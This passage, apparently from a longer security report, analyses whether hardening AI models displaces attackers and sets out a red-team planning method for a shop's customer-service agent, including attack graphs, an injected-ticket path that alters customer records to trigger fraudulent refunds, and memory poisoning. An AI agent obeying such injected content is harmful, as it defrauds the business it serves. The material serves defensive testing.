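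Bank transfers may be a newer example of displacement. In one kind of scam, the victim means to pay a genuine firm, but a criminal substitutes his own account details. Banks can catch some of these by checking that the account name matches and by showing a warning. In the other kind, the victim knowingly pays the criminal for an investment that doesn't exist or goods that never arrive, so a name check is little help. In 2025 losses from the first kind fell to about £139 million, while those from the second rose by 35% to £437 million.

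The changes in losses are consistent with displacement in direction but not in size. Working back from the percentages, losses to substituted accounts fell by only about £21 million in 2025, while losses to crooked payees rose by about £113 million. At most a fifth of the rise could therefore be money the same criminals had stopped making through substituted accounts. UK Finance also warns that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, which means many of the cases in the 2025 figures began before 2025.

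### Airport metal detectors and Office macros

Terrorists are closer than card thieves to the determined attacker of security theory, because they can choose among several methods and don't need each attack to make money. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modeled the number of attacks of each type as depending on the recent numbers of every type, then estimated how each new policy changed the pattern of attacks.

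Research on terrorism found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists barricade themselves in with hostages. The detectors also reduced one kind of attack elsewhere, attacks on diplomats. Fortifying embassies reduced the sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after count, because the model allows for trends and for links between attack types. But the analysis has no comparison group of terrorists unaffected by metal detectors, so it relies on the model's prediction of what would have happened without them. Other events of the 1970s could also have changed terrorists' choices. Incident counts also don't measure severity. If ten fewer hijackings led to ten more assassinations, the number of attacks would stay the same, but far fewer people would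 be in danger.

The closest precedent in computer security involves *macros*, small programs inside Word and Excel files that criminals used to install malware when someone opened an attachment. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that Office would block two kinds of macro by default. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using the more common kind fell from just under 70 in the first month to just over 21 in the last.

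Attackers turned to file types that the block didn't cover. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that the number of campaigns using container files (which pack other files inside them) or Windows shortcut files rose by 175% over the same period. Information Security Buzz reports that the use of shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%, and that distributors of well-known malware such as Emotet used these file types.

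The speed of the change and the involvement of established groups make displacement the most plausible explanation. It is harder to say how complete the displacement was, because a large percentage increase can start from very few campaigns. Campaigns using the more common kind of macro fell by about 49 a month. A 175% rise in container and shortcut campaigns would replace all 49 only if there had been at least 28 a month to begin with. Microsoft's changes reached users during 2022, so some attackers may have switched in response to the announcements, before the block took effect.

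Microsoft withdrew the block in July 2022 after customers complained, then restored it within weeks. A longer withdrawal would have been a useful test of displacement, since attackers who had abandoned macros because of the block would be expected to return to them.

Attackers' next shift was just as quick. In the first three months of 2023, several criminal groups sent large numbers of malicious files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March and credits Microsoft's move in April to block dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents. IBM also found that malicious disk images, one of the container types that had replaced macros, became less common in 2023, while other file types increased.

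Whether the criminals changed routes depends on how finely the defender divides the routes. They still sent attachments by email, so a company that counted attacks by entry point would have recorded no change. But a company whose only protection was the macro block would in effect have faced a new interface. The same ambiguity will arise with AI agents. If a fraudster moves an instruction from the text of a ticket to an attached image, he is still using the ticket interface, but a filter that reads only text will miss the instruction.

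### Spam after the McColo shutdown

Attackers sometimes rebuild the route they lost instead of switching to a different one. On 11 November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm. Its customers included the operators of several large botnets, who used its servers to send instructions to the hijacked computers in them. SC Media's *Spam levels remain down following McColo shutdown* reports that worldwide spam fell by as much as 70%.

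*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found an immediate fall in spam from 87% of the regions that sent it. No quick rise elsewhere offset the fall, presumably because spammers had lost control of their botnets and so had no sending capacity to move.

But spam was back to its old volume by the second half of March, according to Google findings cited by eWeek (2009), and it had grown by an average of 1.2% a day in the first quarter. Compounded over 90 days, that is almost a threefold increase, about enough to recover from a drop to a third of the original level. Google suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less spam, so that losing one host would hurt them less.

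If spam stayed at about a third of its old level until January and then grew at Google's rate, the shutdown prevented roughly two months' worth of spam. That is a large gain from two companies cutting off one customer, even though it didn't last. Action against sellers of stolen AI accounts, such as Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, may have a similar effect, interrupting the trade until somebody sets up a replacement.

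The shutdown also illustrates a measurement problem. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some customers, the provider rejected mail sent to addresses that didn't exist. This rule stopped up to 900,000 messages a day before the shutdown and about 50,000 afterward. Lists of known spamming computers also caught proportionately less after the shutdown. McColo's botnets had evidently sent a particular kind of spam, and the remaining spammers behaved differently.

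Anyone who measured spam with only the first rule would have thought it had almost disappeared. The household-goods company could make the same mistake if it measured attacks by counting the tickets its filter blocks. That count falls when fraudsters stop using the phrases the filter looks for, whether they have given up, reworded their tickets or moved to web pages.

### How often crime moves

Cases in which crime moved make better stories, so a list of famous examples will exaggerate displacement. Criminologists have tried to correct for this by collecting evaluations regardless of outcome. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks and street lighting to make a particular crime harder to commit, instead of trying to reform criminals.

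Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 checked for displacement or diffusion, making 574 checks in total. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of these checks and diffusion in 27%. In most of the others, nearby crime did not clearly change in either direction. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when displacement does occur, it tends to be smaller than the gains from the defence.

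These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a much weaker standard than proving that the defence caused it. One evaluation could also contribute several checks, so the 574 checks are not independent. Evaluators also usually look for displaced crime nearby, so they would miss a burglar who moved to another city or took up card fraud. The displacement figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

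Later reviews of policing in high-crime areas found similar results. Crime fell where the police concentrated their efforts, and the average change in the surrounding areas was too small to distinguish from chance, with some tendency towards a fall. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) concludes that displacement is possible but is frequently outweighed by offenders giving up and by benefits spreading to unprotected places.

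According to EUCPN, offenders who give up do so because many crimes depend on a convenient opportunity in a particular place, such as an industrial estate that is deserted at night. A teenager who would climb a low fence there may not travel across the city to find another. Diffusion can happen because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. A thief who hears that the police are watching one car park may avoid the next one as well.

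Both mechanisms could work for AI systems. A customer who has never committed fraud might type a false claim into a chat box because it is easy, then give up when the agent asks for a photograph of the broken kettle. If the company closes the accounts of people it catches in the chat box, those people also lose access to the ticket system. A fraudster who fails in the chat box may assume that the ticket system has the same protection.

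Still, the criminological average is probably too optimistic for professional attackers online. A burglar has to travel to his next target and get to know the area, while someone sending malicious attachments can just change the file type. The macro case, in which criminals had an established business and an easy alternative, is a better guide to them. The reviews are more useful for casual fraud, where most offenders have no business to protect and little determination.

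### Attacks on AI systems

AI developers have made some routes substantially harder to attack. In Anthropic's July tests without extra safeguards, attackers needed roughly nine to thirteen times as many attempts per success against Claude Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. The average rose from about 14 to about 179 in coding, from 14 to 185 in computer use, and from 3 to 27 in the browser. The increase in coding may be partly an artefact, since the automated attacker had practised on earlier models.

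Whether that would move attackers depends on what an attack costs and what it earns. If each attempt cost $2, an invented price, the cost of a success would rise from about $6 to $54 through the browser and from $28 to $357 through code. A fraudster after a $100 refund would give up on code. He would have no reason to leave the browser, despite the ninefold increase in effort, because he would still make a profit there, though a smaller one.

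These test results also can't show where attackers go, because Anthropic, like the organisers of the Gray Swan competition, fixed the point of attack in each test.

According to Amazon, the criminal who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls moved on to softer targets when he met stronger defences. Those defences may not have caused any extra break-ins elsewhere, because he was scanning the internet in bulk and probably had the softer targets on his list already. Hardening one firewall displaces an attack to a second victim only if the attacker has limited time or money and would otherwise have left that victim alone.

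The two LiteLLM attacks fit better with the idea that hardening one route moves attackers to another, since the second came by a new route after the company had rebuilt its release process. But two attacks on one company can't establish a trend, and there is no comparison group.

Timing alone is not enough to establish the broader claim that criminals attack AI companies' suppliers because the models themselves have become harder to fool. More robust models and a series of poisoned packages both appeared in 2026, but at least three other explanations would produce the same timing. Each leads to a prediction that displacement does not.

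| Explanation for a rise in supply-chain attacks | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Displacement from hardened models | The rise follows the hardening, and some of the attackers previously used prompt injection |
| More integrations to attack | The number of attacks per integration stays about the same |
| Better detection | Defenders find malware sooner, and losses rise less than reports do |
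| General growth in supply-chain crime | Packages unrelated to AI suffer a similar rise |

The number of integrations is growing. Developers installed LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week around the time of the March attack and about 23 million times a week by October. That growth alone could increase attacks reaching LiteLLM's users by anywhere from 15% to 50%, even if attackers kept the same methods. Remote card fraud presents the same problem, since it more than tripled while online shopping grew even faster.

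Better detection can raise the number of reported attacks even when the number of actual attacks stays the same. If criminals poison 100 packages every year and researchers find 20 one year and 40 the next, the reported number doubles. Security firms now scan new releases automatically, and the malicious Tensorlake release was detected within about 11 minutes. For prompt injection, the bias can run the other way. A company that starts logging injection attempts on the day it installs a filter will have no record of earlier attempts, so the filter will seem to have attracted attackers.

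General growth in supply-chain crime is a strong alternative to the explanation that hardening moved the attacks. The attackers who hit LiteLLM in March were collecting passwords, and AI software was one of their many targets. Nothing suggests that they had first tried to get the passwords by prompting a language model.

General growth in attacks and wider use of AI packages can together explain a rise that looks like displacement. Suppose, hypothetically, that attacks on AI packages rise from 20 to 60 in a year when models become much harder to fool. If attacks on other packages double over the same year, general growth alone would bring the number to 40. If the use of AI packages also grows by half compared with the rest, the expected number is 60, which accounts for the whole rise without any displacement.

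Any rise that remained after these adjustments might have occurred because AI companies' suppliers now hold more valuable things, such as keys to expensive models, which makes them more attractive targets. After the October attack on LiteLLM, the thieves tested whether stolen Amazon keys gave access to language models. A defender has reason to expect that hardening a model will further increase attacks on suppliers only if displacement contributed to the rise.

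A move by attackers from closed models to open-weight ones would be even harder to detect. The closed model's provider would ban fewer accounts, which would look like deterrence, and it couldn't track users who had left to run another model privately. Investigators might still find evidence of the switch on seized computers or in criminals' discussions, where they could ask people which model they used before and why they changed.

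### Data that would isolate the effect

Incident reports could become far more useful for measuring displacement with little extra effort. A provider or insurer would need the date of each attack, the interface the attacker used first, the interface that finally worked, and the amount lost. It would also need failed attempts, since a fraudster who tries the chat box three times before filing a ticket shows which interface he prefers. Linking attempts by the same account or payment details would distinguish attackers who switched interfaces from new ones. To calculate attacks per integration, the provider or insurer would also need the number of integrations in use each month.

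An experiment would give better evidence than any of these records. A company that supplies customer-service agents to thousands of shops usually can't turn on a new ticket filter for all of them in one day. If it chose the order at random, it could fairly test whether attacks through web pages rose at shops with the filter compared with shops still waiting for it. No shop would go without the filter for longer than the rollout would take anyway.

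Fraudsters might respond by moving to the shops without the filter, which would bias the comparison as in the example of the quotient. The supplier could measure this movement by varying the share of protected shops across many language markets, with each market's share drawn at random. Suppose it at first protects 20% of shops selling in French and 80% of those selling in German. Unprotected shops in the markets where most shops have the filter should suffer more fraud than those elsewhere if hardening drives fraudsters to neighbouring shops, and less if it drives them out of the business. This works only to the extent that fraudsters tend to stay within one market, which a good translation model makes less likely.

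For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in attacks at the usual significance level, the comparison group alone would have to record about 430 attacks. That figure assumes the attacks are independent, which they usually aren't, because one criminal may be responsible for hundreds. A single shop could never collect enough, but a large supplier or a group of insurers might.

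A study would also have to run long enough for attackers to adapt. Spammers took about four months to recover from the McColo shutdown, and attackers had largely replaced macros within eight months. British losses to counterfeit cards fell at first and didn't peak until 2008, three years after Chip and PIN became mandatory. A study that stopped after three months could report that a defence had ended an attack when the attackers were still looking for another way in.

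## How a red team can cover the weakly guarded routes

A red team can plan its tests without knowing whether hardening one interface moves attackers to another, but it has to choose what to test because it can't attack every part of an agent thoroughly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes the usual aim as "coverage", a comprehensive view of the harm a system could do, but says the field lacks a coherent theory. The following procedure is one way to choose.

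1. List every interface, with who can write to it, what it can reach, who owns it and when somebody last tested it.
2. Start from the harms the company fears and trace the paths back to the interfaces.
3. Estimate what each step costs the attacker and how often it works.
4. Divide the testing effort according to the harm each interface can lead to.
5. Test with attackers who adapt to the defences.
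6. Repeat the affected parts after each new defence or integration.

### An inventory with owners and dates

The first two facts about an interface show how useful it would be to an attacker, while the owner and last test date show how likely the company is to have neglected it. The owners and dates in this inventory are invented.

| Interface | Who can write to it or use it | What it can reach | Owner | Last test |
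|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Any customer | One conversation, and refunds up to the agent's limit | Customer service | Last month |
| Ticket text | Anyone who can file a ticket | Later sessions, customer records and refunds | Customer service | March |
| Ticket attachments | Anyone who can file a ticket | The same as ticket text | Nobody | Never |
| Web pages | Page owners, and anyone who can post there | Any session that opens the page, and refunds | Web team | June |
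| Agent's memory | The agent, using anything it reads | All later sessions | Nobody | Never |
| Skill files | Their authors | Every task of that kind | Operations | Never |
| Tool servers | The suppliers that run them | Every session that uses the tool | Purchasing | Never |
| Gateway package | Its maintainers | All model traffic and the provider key | Engineering | May (code scan only) |
| Staff accounts | Employees | The agent's settings and tools | IT | January |
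| Vendor tokens | The vendors that hold them | Whatever data the token opens | Purchasing | Never |

If the red team asked each department to list its own interfaces, it would miss the attachments and the memory, because nobody owns them. The team can check its inventory against the seven layers in Chu's survey, and somebody should be able to explain why any layer has no entry. This inventory has no row for messages between agents, which is right only while the company runs a single agent.

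The team can also ask the agent what tools it has. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes additions to ATLAS, the American non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Several of them involve discovering an agent's configuration, including its tool definitions and the events that trigger it. An attacker could use these techniques to list the agent's tools, and the team can do the same to find any that are missing from the company's inventory.

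For interfaces that store what people write to them, the inventory should include how long the text stays there. Chu classifies attacks by how long they take to work and finds that no benchmark in the survey covers attacks that build up across sessions, so the company has to design its own memory test. A tester could plant a false note on Monday, end the session, and check a week later whether an unrelated ticket leads to a refund. Chu cites a 2025 attack called MINJA that inserted false entries into agents' memories 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. That figure covers only insertion, so the team would still have to measure how often the agent acts on a false entry.

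### From the harm back to the interface

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) starts from what the attacker wants. A tester who instead starts at the chat box and looks for odd behaviour will find plenty, but much of it will be of no use to an attacker. For each goal, the paper builds an *attack-defence tree*, a diagram with the goal at the top, the ways to reach it underneath, and defences attached to the steps they obstruct. The branches cover users, the web application, the model and its tools, so one tree can contain attacks that different specialists would normally test separately.

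For a fraudulent refund, the team would start by asking what can issue one, which is the agent's refund tool. The agent uses that tool when the information it has read indicates that the shop owes a customer money. That information could come from the chat, a ticket, a courier's web page, a skill file or the customer's record. The team would then ask what can change the customer's record, and find that the agent can when it processes a ticket. A ticket could therefore lead to a refund by changing the record first. A tester who only checked whether a ticket could trigger a refund directly would miss this path.

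Security researchers draw such paths as *attack graphs*. The 2013 survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* traces the term to 1998 work by Phillips and Swiler. Each node is a state the system can be in during an attack. Software generates the graph from a list of known attacks, a description of the system and a profile of the attacker. The profile matters because different attackers can take different steps.

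*ATAG* (2025) applies the method to AI agents. It uses logical rules to generate the graph, then sorts all the paths by risk. Under one rule, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it accepts input, its model has a known weakness to injection, and nothing sanitises the input. An agent with an input filter would count as safe from injection, although in Anthropic's tests such safeguards often reduced attacks without stopping them. The company would do better to keep the path in the graph and give it a lower chance of success.

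With ten interfaces, a whiteboard is enough for a first version of the graph. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a tool for AI penetration-testing agents that adds to its graph as the test proceeds. A human team can do the same, since it will discover undocumented connections.

### The likeliest path

The cost comparison for refund fraud used made-up chances of 0.5% for a whole attack working through a web page and 5% for one working through a ticket. Suppose instead that those figures apply only to the first step, and that the later steps have their own made-up chances. A malicious web page misleads the agent 0.5% of the time, and the agent then issues an unconfirmed refund 80% of the time. A malicious ticket misleads the agent 5% of the time, the agent then changes the customer's record 50% of the time, and the changed record leads to a refund 80% of the time.

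| Path | Chance of each step | Chance of the whole path | Sum of −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, refund | 0.5%, 80% | 0.4% | 5.52 |
| Ticket, customer record, refund | 5%, 50%, 80% | 2% | 3.91 |

The ticket path is five times as likely to succeed as the web page path, even though it has an extra step. Ranking paths by their number of steps would have put the web page first. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) criticizes that metric for the same reason, and adds that an attacker's skill may lead him to a longer path.

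With two paths, the team can multiply the chances of the steps along each. A large graph may contain thousands of paths, but a computer can use the values in the last column to find the best one without listing them all. Standard route-finding methods, like those in a satnav, look for the path with the smallest total distance. Chances multiply instead of adding, but the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If each step has a length of −ln *p*, where *p* is its chance of success and ln is the natural logarithm, more likely steps are shorter, and the shortest path is the one most likely to succeed. The two sums differ by 1.61, which is ln 5, so the shorter path is five times as likely to succeed. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on designing secure networks, also uses logarithms this way.

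Simpler weights can pick out the wrong path. *Graphene* (2023) scores how easily an attacker can exploit each weakness, subtracts each score from the maximum, and adds up the results along each path. If the company turned its chances into scores out of ten and did the same, the web page path would total 11.95 and the ticket path 16.5, so the web page path would look shorter even though it is less likely. Adding up the results penalises long paths too heavily to find the most likely one, though *Graphene*'s scores are not probabilities and its ranking may suit the networks it was built for.

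The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a step's chance of success can't be set to exactly zero. *FASHION* gives a blocked step a very small chance instead. A red team should assume a higher one. If 300 attempts on a step have all failed, the team can reasonably use 1%, as explained below, and see whether the path still matters.

Each figure also has to be the chance that a step works *given that the earlier ones did*. The agent might issue a refund 80% of the time when a customer's record supports it, but only 10% of the time when the only support is a web page. The refund step then needs two entries in the graph, one for each situation. A step that requires two separate preparations, such as a forged order and a forged approval, needs a tree instead of a simple path.

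Rough estimates are often good enough to set priorities. With the other figures unchanged, the ticket path still ranks higher unless the chance that a ticket misleads the agent is below 1%, compared with the estimated 5%. The team should refine a number only if a plausible error in it would change what they test or fix.

### Costs along the path and shared steps

The path most likely to succeed isn't always the cheapest, partly because an attacker can sometimes keep the steps he has completed when a later one fails. Suppose each step on the ticket path costs the fraudster $2. If he has to start again with a new ticket whenever a step fails, each attempt costs $2.15 on average, because he rarely reaches the later steps. He succeeds in 2% of attempts, so each refund costs him $107.50 on average, and he loses $7.50 if the refund is $100.

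But a false entry in a customer's record may stay there. If the fraudster can retry each step without repeating the earlier ones, his expected cost is the sum of each step's cost divided by its chance:

$2/0.05 + $2/0.5 + $2/0.8 = $46.50

The fraud is now profitable, although none of the chances has changed. Testers should therefore record what remains after a failed attack as well as whether it failed. If a refused refund were the only failure that sent him back to the start, his expected cost would rise to only $57.50. Closing the ticket and undoing its changes after any refusal would raise his expected cost back to $107.50 and make the fraud unprofitable.

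Both paths end in the same refund, so one confirmation step guards both. If confirmation cut the chance of the refund going through from 80% to 8%, an attack's chance of success would fall to 0.2% on the ticket path and 0.04% on the web path. A better ticket filter would protect only the ticket path. MITRE (2026) looked for such shared steps in incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. It mapped attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on.

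*Graphene* also looks for a small set of fixes, but requires the set to touch every link in the graph. In the refund example, the company would have to fix the web page, the ticket and the refund step, although fixing the refund step alone would break every path. The longer list would still be useful if the company doubted that employees would check refunds carefully, since their confirmation would otherwise be its only defence.

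### Dividing a thousand attempts

Once the team knows which interfaces matter, it has to decide how many times to attack each. If every attack fails, the number of attempts puts an upper bound on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 attempts with no successes, the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

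Suppose the team can make 1,000 attempts across three interfaces and weights each interface by the harm an attack through it could do. It divides the attempts in proportion to the weights, and every attempt fails.

| Interface | Harm weight | Attempts | Upper bound on success rate | Weight × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text | 5 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| Web pages | 3 | 300 | 1.0% | 0.03 |
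| Chat box | 2 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.03 |

This split makes the largest weighted bound as small as possible, because moving attempts from one interface to another would raise the first one's bound above 0.03. The same reasoning applies to dividing a defence budget, except that here the team equalises its uncertainty instead of the attacker's potential gain.

If the team used all 1,000 attempts on the chat box out of habit, its weighted bound there would fall to 0.006, but the success rate through tickets or web pages could still be anything up to 100%. The first attempts on a neglected interface lower the bound far more than the last ones on a familiar interface. Sixty failures on an untested interface lower it from 100% to 5%, whereas the last 60 of 1,000 failures on the chat box lower it from 0.32% to 0.30%. The company could make 60 attempts on each of the ten interfaces in its inventory and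 have 400 left for the ones that matter most, although some, such as the gateway package, need a different kind of test.

Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in all three together, the team should use about 4.1/*n* instead of 3/*n*, which raises the weighted bound to 0.041.

Often at least one attempt will succeed. If the true success rate for attacks through tickets were 5%, the team would have a better than 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 60 attempts. After a success, the team should stop trying to calculate a bound, have the company fix the weakness, and restart the count, because the earlier failures were against a different system.

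### Why clustered attempts prove less

The bound of 3/*n* assumes independent attempts, and attacks on AI agents rarely are. In Anthropic's test of the browser with auto mode switched on, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Treating these as 1,290 independent attempts would give a bound of 0.23%. But if one attempt fails because a scenario is hard, the next nine will probably fail for the same reason. Counting each scenario once gives

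1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

which is ten times as high. This is a bound on the share of scenarios that ten such attempts would break, not on the success rate of a single attempt.

Statisticians have an approximate correction for intermediate cases. If each scenario gets *m* attempts and the correlation between two attempts in the same scenario is *ρ*, then *n* attempts count as about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,290 attempts would count as about 235, which gives a bound of 1.3%. When every attempt has failed, a red team can't estimate the correlation from the results, so counting scenarios instead of attempts is safer. In computer use, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in a single scenario, which suggests the correlation can be high.

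The company therefore learns more about its average risk from 500 different ticket situations than from 500 attempts on one. But an adaptive attacker needs several tries at the same situation to learn anything, so a reasonable compromise would be 50 situations with ten tries each. If none broke, the team could say that ten tries by an attacker of that skill would break fewer than about 5.8% of such situations. This claim is weaker than the 0.6% in the table, but the company could defend it.

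Even a statistical bound assumes that the test situations are a fair sample of real ones. A tester who invents 50 complaints about kettles has not sampled the complaints that customers send. The company could instead draw situations at random from last year's tickets, remove personal details, and add the attacks to them. Criminals will still think of attacks that the testers did not, and no statistical bound covers those.

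### Adaptive testers and combined safeguards

CAISI, a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concluded from its first experiments on hijacking agents that evaluations need to be adaptive. Red teaming can reveal new weaknesses even in a system that handles the known attacks. For the household-goods company, adaptive evaluation means letting testers read the agent's responses, telling them how the filter works, and giving them enough time to revise their attacks.

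The company can also let testers choose the interface by telling them only to obtain a refund. The Gray Swan competition did not give testers this choice. A record of which interface they tried first, and where they went after a fix, would show which routes a capable person finds easiest. Criminals might choose different ones, since testers get paid either way and don't risk prison.

Testers should attack the safeguards together, as a criminal would have to. If one team tests the ticket filter and another tests the model without the filter, the company learns how often each fails but not how often both fail on the same ticket.

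A single success rate for the combined system doesn't show whether the model or a control outside it stopped the failed attacks. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, proposes sorting every attempt into one of four outcomes: the model recognises the attack and refuses; it starts to comply and then stops by itself; it complies fully but an outside control blocks the action; or the attack succeeds. The table shows invented results for two agents, each attacked 100 times.

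| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 90 | 8 |
| Model starts, then stops | 4 | 2 |
| Outside control blocks it | 4 | 88 |
| Attack succeeds | 2 | 2 |

Both agents have an attack success rate of 2%, but the second depends almost entirely on its outside control. If that control were an employee approving refunds, a busy week could make the agent much less safe. Han tried the scheme on 1,000 cases from 15 combinations of agent software and model, and says the scale was chosen to demonstrate the method, not to rank agents.

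To sort the outcomes, the team has to see what passed between the agent and the model. Han records this traffic at the gateway, where neither the agent nor the attacker can alter the record. The household-goods company already has a gateway and could do the same, but it should delete secrets from the logs and restrict who can read them. LiteLLM believes the October attackers found its engineers' access tokens in this kind of log.

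### What a test is worth

Schneier, in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, rejects both the view of some security people that every network needs regular penetration tests and the view of others that the tests waste money. *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (Böhme and Félegyházi, 2010) shows when the tests are worth their cost by adding them to the iterated weakest-link model. In each round, the defender can pay *c* for a test, which has a chance *p* of finding the weak point that an attacker would use next. The defender fixes whatever the test finds. If a profitable weak point remains, the attacker uses it, and the defender can then fix it.

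Suppose twelve weak points are open, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000, a test costs $500 and always works, and each defence costs $1,000 per round. Without tests, the defender suffers twelve attacks, one for each weak point, and loses $300,000. With a test in every round, the defender fixes two weak points per round and suffers six attacks, which saves $150,000. Paying for defences earlier costs an extra $42,000 by Böhme and Félegyházi's formula, and the tests cost $3,000, which leaves the defender $105,000 better off.

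Böhme and Félegyházi also prove that a defender who starts testing should continue until the system is secure. In their example, the first test brings a net gain of $12,500 and the sixth $22,500, because each later test brings forward fewer rounds of spending on defences. Many companies stop too early. Böhme and Félegyházi cite work by Arkin and others on managers who stop after the first round of tests because "having found the issues" gives them a false sense of security.

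In their main numerical example, a defender who can buy tests should start with fewer defences and use the tests to find out where to add more. For a range of costs and levels of uncertainty, testing raises the losses prevented per dollar of security spending by as much as 50 cents. Testing can lower that return when a test costs ten times as much as a defence, but it can still increase the defender's total profit.

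The model optimistically assumes that a successful test always finds the weak point an attacker would use next. A team that attacks only the chat box can't find a weakness in ticket attachments, so *p* is zero for that weakness however skilled the testers are. The model also assumes that fixes always work and that no new weak points appear. A company that connects its agent to a new tool every month never reaches the theorem's stopping point.

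Testing before release can be worth even more. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) extends the same weakest-link model to design reviews and security tests during development. These reduce the defender's uncertainty and remove weaknesses, which makes the remaining attacks more expensive. The returns below are in thousands of dollars per round, with a maximum of 50.

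| Design reviews | Tests before release | Best number of defences at release | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 39.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 24 | 3 | 44.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 3 | 42.6 |

These figures are probably expected returns per period, although the paper labels them as returns on security investment, which is a ratio. Without reviews or tests, a defender who knows every attack's cost gets 33.5, the same amount per round as in Böhme and Moore's original example. Heitzenrater's *Software Security Investment Modelling for Decision-Support* (2017) also uses the label "expected return per period" for a chart with the same settings.

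One review and one test produce nearly half of the largest gain in the table, and going from 8 reviews and 24 tests to 25 of each reduces the return. The exact numbers depend on assumptions, including that a review is 60% effective and a test 30%. A bigger problem for AI agents is that the model covers a standalone system and excludes "any concern over interfaces, integration, or existing frameworks", which are the household-goods company's main concerns. Heitzenrater's thesis does identify as hazards components that a developer neither built nor owns, and connections to less carefully built systems. Early testing is probably still worthwhile for such a company, but it can't replace tests of the connected system.

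### What NIST, OWASP and MITRE cover

Published guidance helps the company more with finding attacks to try than with deciding how to divide its effort. NIST's work on agents focuses on measuring hijacking, and NIST recommends adaptive evaluations and continuous improvement of shared test frameworks. NIST's centre also worked on the paper about the Gray Swan competition. NIST describes such contests as a unique way to assess AI systems' security under attack.

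NIST was still developing wider guidance on securing agents in 2026. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the centre asked industry how it measures and improves agent security. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive replies in March.

OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, publishes ranked lists of common risks, including one for applications built on language models. Such a list is useful for checking that the team hasn't forgotten a whole kind of attack, but it doesn't show whether prompt injection is more likely to come through the company's tickets or its web pages. Heitzenrater and colleagues point out that reviews based on top-ten lists follow "yesterday's attack".

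MITRE's ATLAS is the most useful of the three for tracing paths, because it describes what attackers do at each stage. The 2025 update added techniques for stealing credentials from an agent's configuration, taking data from the databases it consults, and sending data out through its tools. The security firm Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques from that work. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, has also started to cover AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version added techniques that target AI or use it. The company needs both catalogues, since a path may begin with a stolen staff password and end in the agent's refund tool.

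A catalogue lists what attackers can do, not how often their attacks work against a particular shop. Ready-made tests may also start with the familiar interface. MITRE (2026) describes playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, whose first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Chatbots are a sensible place to start building tools, but a company that ran only those scenarios would repeat the habit that left its ticket attachments untested.

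### How the scope goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to divide the test the way the company divides its staff. In the refund example, customer service owns the tickets, another team may own the customer records, and finance owns the refunds. Each could test its own part and find nothing wrong, because agents are supposed to update records from tickets and to pay refunds that the records support. Only someone who tests all three together can see the fraud. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends testing interactions between components for this reason, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that testing only the AI parts, or only the ordinary software, fails to imitate real adversaries. The company could make one person responsible for each harm, such as fraudulent refunds, and let that person test every step that leads to it.

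Contracts also leave a gap, because an outside testing firm will usually agree to attack only what its client owns. This excludes the gateway's maintainers, the tool servers and the vendors. The restriction is reasonable, but managers who read a clean report may not notice it. The company should keep the excluded interfaces in the inventory, mark them as untested, and look for other ways to examine them.

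What a red team finds also depends on which version of the system it tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists which versions testers can access among the main decisions in planning a campaign. A test of the agent without its memory, or with a dummy refund tool that accepts only perfectly formatted requests, may miss attacks that would work on the real system.

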